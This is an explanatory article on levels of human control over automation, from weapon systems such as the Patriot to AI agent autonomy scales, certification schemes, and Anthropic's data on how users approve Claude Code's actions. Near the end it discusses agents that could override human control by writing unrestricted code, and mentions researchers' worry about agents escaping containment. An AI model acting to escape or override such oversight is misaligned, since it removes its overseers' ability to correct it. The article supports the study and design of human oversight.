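Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, proposed a finer scale of human control. It follows the ten levels closely, including the restricted time for a veto.

| Sharkey's level | How the attack happens | Nearest of the ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | 1 |
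| 2 | A program provides a list of targets and a person chooses | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve the attack | 5 |
| 4 | A program selects the target and a person has a restricted time to veto the attack | 6 |
| 5 | A program selects the target and attacks without human involvement | 7 to 10 |

Sharkey accepted level 2 of his scale only if the person had the time and information to deliberate about each target. He rejected level 3, although it keeps a human in the loop, because automation bias would lead people to approve targets the program had selected. He thought a short veto window made this worse.

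The US Department of Defense chose a more flexible test. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "levels" here doesn't refer to a scale. The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot, and a commander can exercise judgment beforehand by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to switch a weapon on. This resembles the repair program at Etsy, where engineers chose the action in advance and a computer determined when to carry it out.

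This flexibility makes practical sense because a ship facing twenty incoming missiles may not survive if a sailor has to approve each interception, whereas a patrol in a town can often wait. But "appropriate" gives an outsider very little to check. Two lawyers could disagree about whether the same fifteen-second veto window allows enough judgment, and the phrase provides no way to resolve their disagreement.

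In the same year as the original directive, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended against using levels of autonomy to design military systems. It objected that the levels focus designers on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operators work together. The levels also suggest that a vehicle can run at one level for a whole mission, whereas a drone might fly to an area by itself, search it with an analyst's help and wait for approval before firing. The board wanted designers to consider instead who makes which decision at each phase of the mission, and what they would gain or lose by automating it.

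### Fifteen seconds to say no

The Patriot air-defence missile system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve a launch, and an automatic mode, in which the operator has a limited time to reject the computer's decision. These correspond to levels 5 and 6 respectively. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that crews typically left the system in automatic mode, which gave them about 15 seconds to reject a launch.

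Patriot batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado in friendly airspace. Two days later, the pilot of an American F-16 received a warning that a hostile radar was targeting the aircraft and fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. On 2 April, another Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning from a mission.

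Patriot batteries close to one another could also produce false targets on their operators' screens, so an operator in automatic mode had to decide within 15 seconds whether a target was real and, if so, whether it was friendly. Cummings and colleagues consider this too little time to do either properly. They add that, after the investigations, the US Army admitted that it had no standard for Patriot training, that its procedures for automatic operation were unclear, and that operators commonly lost track of aircraft.

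The three researchers report a belief that problems in the automatic mode caused the incidents, but the details they give only partly support this. In the F-16 case, the Patriot didn't fire, and the pilot mistakenly decided to attack. In the two aircraft losses, the effect of the short veto window can't be separated from the effects of false targets and poor training, both of which might also have misled an operator in semi-automatic mode. If approval had been required, there would at least have been no launch when an unsure crew made no decision. But if a real missile had been incoming, failing to launch could have gotten the crew killed.

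The number of decisions matters as well as the time for each. In an experiment that Cummings and colleagues describe, people supervised simulated Tomahawk missiles by giving them high-level instructions. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether the pace of operations was low or high. A human who is formally on the loop for every missile may therefore have no attention left for most of them.

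The operator also needs the right information. The same researchers compared two displays for assigning missiles to missions. One, which they place at level 2, gave detailed data with simple filtering. The other, which they place at level 3, used graphics and a search program to narrow the options. In preliminary results, military personnel generally found the detailed display too much work, but felt that the graphical one didn't tell them enough to understand the problem fully. Someone who approves an attack using a graphical display like this may have seen only a summary of the information behind it.

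### Pilots who kept the trigger

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) compared automation that needed a person's approval with automation that didn't. In a flight simulator, twelve pilots followed a path through the sky, corrected warning lights and gauges, and attacked targets on the ground. To attack, they had to recognise a cube, a sphere or a pyramid and release the matching weapon.

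Each pilot flew three four-minute trials by hand and two six-minute trials with automated targeting. Under full automation (roughly level 7 or above), the computer found and identified the target and fired. Under partial automation (roughly level 5), it did everything except fire, so the pilot had to check the target and weapon first. Half the pilots started with full automation and half with partial. In both automated trials, the computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target, so that the pilots had a reason to keep checking it.

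Pilots responded to the lights and gauges in 3.28 seconds on average when they kept control of the weapon, and in 3.81 seconds when the computer fired. Hancock suggests that under full automation they were slower to notice the instruments at the edge of the display because they kept looking towards the targets to see what the computer was doing. Partial automation freed them from the search and ensured that nothing would happen without their consent. Neither condition differed significantly from flying by hand on this measure, and pilots reported no difference in workload.

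The result for flying was less favourable to human control. Hancock reports that pilots followed the path most accurately under full automation, less accurately under partial automation and least accurately by hand. However, the paper also gives average errors of 1.19 for the manual trials and 1.37 for the automated ones, which would mean automation made pilots less accurate. The ranking and the averages can't both be right, so this part of the evidence is hard to use.

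Hancock concludes from pilots' measured performance that they should retain control over the release of weapons. The evidence for this broad conclusion is thin. The clearest advantage of partial automation was that pilots responded to instruments about half a second faster, in trials that lasted minutes and involved twelve pilots, whose flying experience ranged from just under 100 hours to 5,500. The experiment didn't measure the pilots' targeting under full automation, because the computer did it, and their targeting in the other conditions was too close to perfect to reveal a difference.

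It also did not include a veto. After the fully automated trial, Hancock asked the pilots how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly, and all but one accounted for the computer's mistake. Those pilots had noticed the wrong weapon, but only after the computer had fired it.

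## How are autonomy levels used for AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, to work towards a goal over several steps. An agent may read a file, send an email and buy a plane ticket within an hour, so its decisions vary far more than those of a car or a missile battery. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several scales for dividing such decisions between people and AI.

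An early one came from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, mainly ranked how capable AI systems are, from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) to "superhuman". They added a separate scale for autonomy:

| Level | How the work is divided | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil |
| 1, AI as a tool | The person controls the task and hands over routine parts | A grammar checker |
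| 2, AI as a consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising a set of documents |
| 3, AI as a collaborator | Person and AI work as equals and coordinate goals and tasks | Training against a chess program |
| 4, AI as an expert | The AI leads; the person gives guidance or does parts of the work | Predicting how proteins fold |
| 5, AI as an agent | The AI works fully autonomously | A personal assistant that acts by itself |

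Greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels of autonomy, but people can still choose lower ones. For example, a learner driver will need a car without automation even when cars can drive themselves everywhere. Morris and colleagues expected level 5 to need a general AI that outperforms 99% of skilled adults at most mental tasks. They were predicting when such agents would work well, but a developer can give a much weaker system the same freedom.

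They cite a 1978 conference paper by Sheridan, Verplank and Brooks, the four-stage model of 2000, and a 2005 review by Sheridan and Parasuraman. In their view, these works describe how much control a designer gives up to the computer, whereas their own scale describes how people and AI work together. This criticism fits the shortened ten levels better than the original table, which had a column for what the human does.

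*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving levels instead. At A.0, a system can act only as its principal (the person or group directing it) dictates. It automates one task at A.1 and a range of tasks at A.2, where the principal must be ready to take over at any time. At A.3, it does most tasks but needs input on critical decisions. It does all tasks in certain circumstances at A.4, and all tasks without oversight at A.5.

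The adaptation is awkward because nobody has a list of "all tasks" for a general-purpose agent, whereas SAE International could define the driving task. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also place ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2, although the user of a chatbot that only answers questions has very little to take over.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a system's autonomy, its efficacy, the complexity of its goals and the range of its tasks. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that could operate a computer, are both at autonomy level A.3, but AlphaGo gets 1 out of 5 for efficacy and Claude gets 3.

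### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They argue that developers can choose this separately from the agent's capability and the environment it works in. They name their five levels, L1 to L5, after the user's role. The last column of the table compares these with Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels.

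| Level and role | What the user does | Nearest of the ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | Plans the work and invokes or approves the agent's actions | 2 to 5 |
| L2, collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can edit its work or take over | No single level, since they share and trade control |
| L3, consultant | Gives preferences and directions while the agent does most of the work | 2 to 5 when the agent asks; 7 or above otherwise |
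| L4, approver | Approves consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck | 5 for flagged actions; 7 or above for the rest |
| L5, observer | Can read the activity log and switch the agent off | 7 or 8 |

The word "consultant" can confuse readers of both papers, because Morris and colleagues use it for an AI that works only when asked, while Feng and colleagues use it for the user of an agent that leads the work.

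Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one agent, keeping its model and tools the same. A user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release in 2022. At L2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it, leaving the reading to the agent and taking on the data analysis. When the agent can't get past a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. Both add their findings to a shared document, and the user can correct the agent's contributions.

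At L4, the user chooses in advance which actions need approval, such as anything involving a login screen. The agent shows its plan but doesn't wait for comments. It asks for passwords where it needs them, drops other articles it can't open, and decides which data to download and analyse. Before writing the report, it proposes a format and waits for the user to accept or reject it.

The format is a level 5 decision on the ten-step scale because nothing happens until the user approves. The choice of data is at level 7 or above, although it could affect the report's conclusions far more than the format. An "approver's" control depends on which actions the agent flags. If the user doesn't specify them, the agent has to recognise consequential actions by itself, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult. They also worry that bored users will approve whatever appears, the same problem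 that led Sharkey to reject human approval of targets selected by a program.

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI agent. An L4 agent could therefore get every approval from software. The person who started the whole system would then have no say over the agent's actions, so for that person the actions would be at level 7 or above on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

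*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng and colleagues, does not cite Sheridan and Verplank, even in the version published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which has a slightly longer reference list. It does build on the scale of Morris and colleagues, so it has an indirect link to the 1978 work. The later *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' own agents by risk, traces levels back to Sheridan and Verplank and adopts the five levels from Feng and colleagues.

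### Certifying a level

Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body, such as a government agency or a non-profit evaluator, could issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model and set of tools in a particular environment. The developer would submit a working agent and evidence that it behaves at that level and no higher, and the body would run its own tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment.

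Certificates could also help developers combine agents. A team of only L1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of only L5 agents might communicate too little for anyone to steer it.

Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as L5 if it reaches a chosen success threshold. If it doesn't, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until it succeeds. The agent's level depends on the least user involvement it needed to succeed.

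Suppose an agent completes 55% of the tasks alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with advice. If the threshold is 80%, it is an L3 agent. If the threshold is 90%, the same agent needs more help and might be L2.

This test also doesn't quite match the certificate, which is supposed to guarantee that an agent won't exceed its permitted autonomy. The test measures how much help the agent needs, and an agent that stops for approval on every test task may still fail to stop on an unfamiliar one. Unless a built-in approval step holds the agent back, a better model will also need less help and get a higher level, even though the scale is meant to treat autonomy separately from capability.

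### Permission, reach and undoing mistakes

Several schemes from 2026 make the separation more explicit. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has six levels for research systems, based on how much people intervene rather than on intelligence or scientific merit. Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil use two scales in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026). They compare an agent to an employee who could do a job unaided but still needs a manager's approval.

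Zheng and colleagues' procedure starts by rating what the agent can do, from C1 to C5. This rating limits the agent's allowed autonomy, which ranges from A1 to A5, so a C4 agent can have at most A4. Reviewers then consider the possible harm, whether people could reverse it, and who would be accountable. If the risk is unacceptable, they lower the allowed level. If it is still unacceptable at A1, the developers have to redesign the application. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3.

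The ceiling is a sensible precaution for a company, but it doesn't hold for automation in general. A thermostat is among the least capable machines, yet it switches the heating on and off without anyone's approval. Feng and colleagues allow for such cases when they say that a weak agent can work autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks.

There is also a legal objection to calling these steps "levels", because the word presents a change of structure as a change of degree. Suppose an agent drafts purchase orders and a manager signs each one. The manager has then decided to make each purchase. If the agent instead places orders under a policy the manager wrote, the manager has delegated the authority to buy, and nobody has considered the particular order that goes wrong. Anyone trying to establish responsibility needs to know which arrangement applied, but "one level higher" suggests only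 a small increase in autonomy.

ExxonMobil's scheme gives this objection some support. At A3 a failure is an unwanted action by a supervised agent, at A4 it usually comes from a design or specification error, and at A5 it reflects a gap in governance. Still, the objection applies more to the numbering than to the distinctions between levels. SAE International already treats its driving levels as labels for different ways of dividing duties, and the levels in agent scales could be treated the same way.

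Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add a scale for an agent's reach. They adapt Feng's autonomy levels and combine them with five levels of "agency", meaning what the agent can perceive and affect:

1. It reasons about information that someone supplies.
2. It uses safe local tools.
3. It reads outside sources but can't change them.
4. It makes outside changes that are easy to reverse, such as creating a draft record.
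5. It makes changes that are costly to undo, such as a payment or a final submission.

Safin and Balta point out that reversibility is a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. A caseworker can amend a pending note even if nobody approved it, while reversing a completed filing may require a formal appeal even if an official approved it. The A3 level in the ExxonMobil scheme partly blurs this distinction because it accepts either approval or reversibility as a safeguard, although approval may prevent a mistake and reversibility lets someone repair it afterwards.

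When autonomy and reach are rated on separate scales, a designer can reduce an agent's reach instead of its autonomy. For example, an agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries can run nearly unattended because it can't alter any official record. Read-only access limits the harm it can do, but a bad summary could still mislead an official who trusts it.

Even here the labels have shifted. At Safin and Balta's L5 the human can intervene, while Feng's observer can only switch the agent off.

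### What users do with the setting

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a February 2026 report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, examined what happens after developers release an agent. It covers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and a sample of nearly a million individual tool uses by customers' agents. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but the user can turn on automatic approval.

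People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. This is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence that they watch carefully. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, while 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who did not interrupt a turn may have been watching closely or not watching at all. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more intervention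 anyway.

The accounts were all opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February was an unusually heavy user and may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. The rise may therefore partly reflect who keeps using the product rather than how people change with experience.

Claude also limits its own autonomy by asking for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked more often than people interrupted it. Among customers' agents, 87% of tool uses on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Claude made these classifications and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. For customers' agents, Anthropic could see only individual tool uses, so it couldn't tell whether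 someone reviewed the results later.

These findings make it hard to assign a single level to a product. With its default settings, Claude Code is at level 5 on the ten-step scale for each action that needs approval. With automatic approval, the same actions are at level 7 or above. When Claude stops to offer a choice of approaches, that decision is at level 2 or 3. Anthropic describes autonomy as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". Feng's certificates could state the highest level a product allows, but a company that bought the product would still not know how its employees were using it.

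Anthropic advises regulators against requiring approval for every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. The company has a commercial interest in that advice, but research on automation bias also gives reason to doubt the value of constant approvals. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 reports that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, so approving every action would mean a great many approvals.

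### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, use levels to argue for a limit. Their scale concerns who controls a program. At the bottom, a model only produces output. Higher up, it chooses between paths in the program, then selects tools, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top, it writes and runs new code. Their argument has four main premises:

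1. Each step up the scale transfers some control from people to the system.
2. Risks to people increase as they give up control. Errors accumulate over many steps, and an agent with more access can do more damage.
3. An agent that can write and run its own code without predefined limits could override human control, because developers can no longer restrict it to code they have checked.
4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against these harms, while agents under partial human control offer a better balance.

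"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" concludes that developers should build only agents over which people retain some control. Its main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

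The first premise is true by definition, since the scale ranks systems by control. For the second, Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, product descriptions and news reports, then assessed fourteen values such as safety, privacy and efficiency. They judged, by reasoning rather than measurement, that risk increases with autonomy for nine of the values and that the other five bring both risks and opportunities.

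Anthropic's data suggest that the second premise is too simple if it concerns autonomy alone. Claude rated groups of similar actions for autonomy and risk on scales from 1 to 10. Automated checks that computer systems were working scored 8.0 for autonomy but 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Some of these actions may have been simulated, and the scores are rough, but the difference makes sense because a mistake with reactive chemicals is worse than a mistaken status report, whether a person or an agent is in charge. Mitchell and colleagues can still reply that giving the chemical-handling agent more autonomy would make it more dangerous.

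The third premise depends on the words "without predefined limits". Programming agents routinely write and run code, often inside a restricted environment or after a user approves it. The argument would rule out many ordinary products if it applied to every agent that writes and runs code. If it applies only to agents whose code runs without any predefined limits, it covers far fewer systems, and the case against them is much stronger.

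This also affects the disagreement with Feng and colleagues, who defend some L5 agents, including those in closed environments such as simulations, where the agent's actions have no effect outside. The two papers can both be right about an agent that writes its own code in a simulation. It could be L5 for Feng, since no user takes part, without being fully autonomous in Mitchell's sense, since it can't go beyond the limits of the simulation.

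Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who cite Mitchell and colleagues, similarly consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited, and it is reliably aligned, meaning it acts as people intend. Someone would still have to show that the containment works, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that safety researchers worry about capable agents escaping it.

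Feng's other case challenges the fourth premise more directly. If a task involves information too complex for the user to understand, the user's interventions may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. Feng and colleagues give no experiment showing this, but an engineer could plausibly mistake a correct calculation for an error and change it. Mitchell and colleagues also weaken their own premise by saying that an agent becomes more useful to its user with every level.

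However, evidence that people make the average result worse would not settle whether they should intervene. An engineer who spoils ten good calculations may also prevent one disaster, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the disaster would be. Such evidence would also be an argument only against routine intervention, since even Feng's L5 agent has an off-switch.
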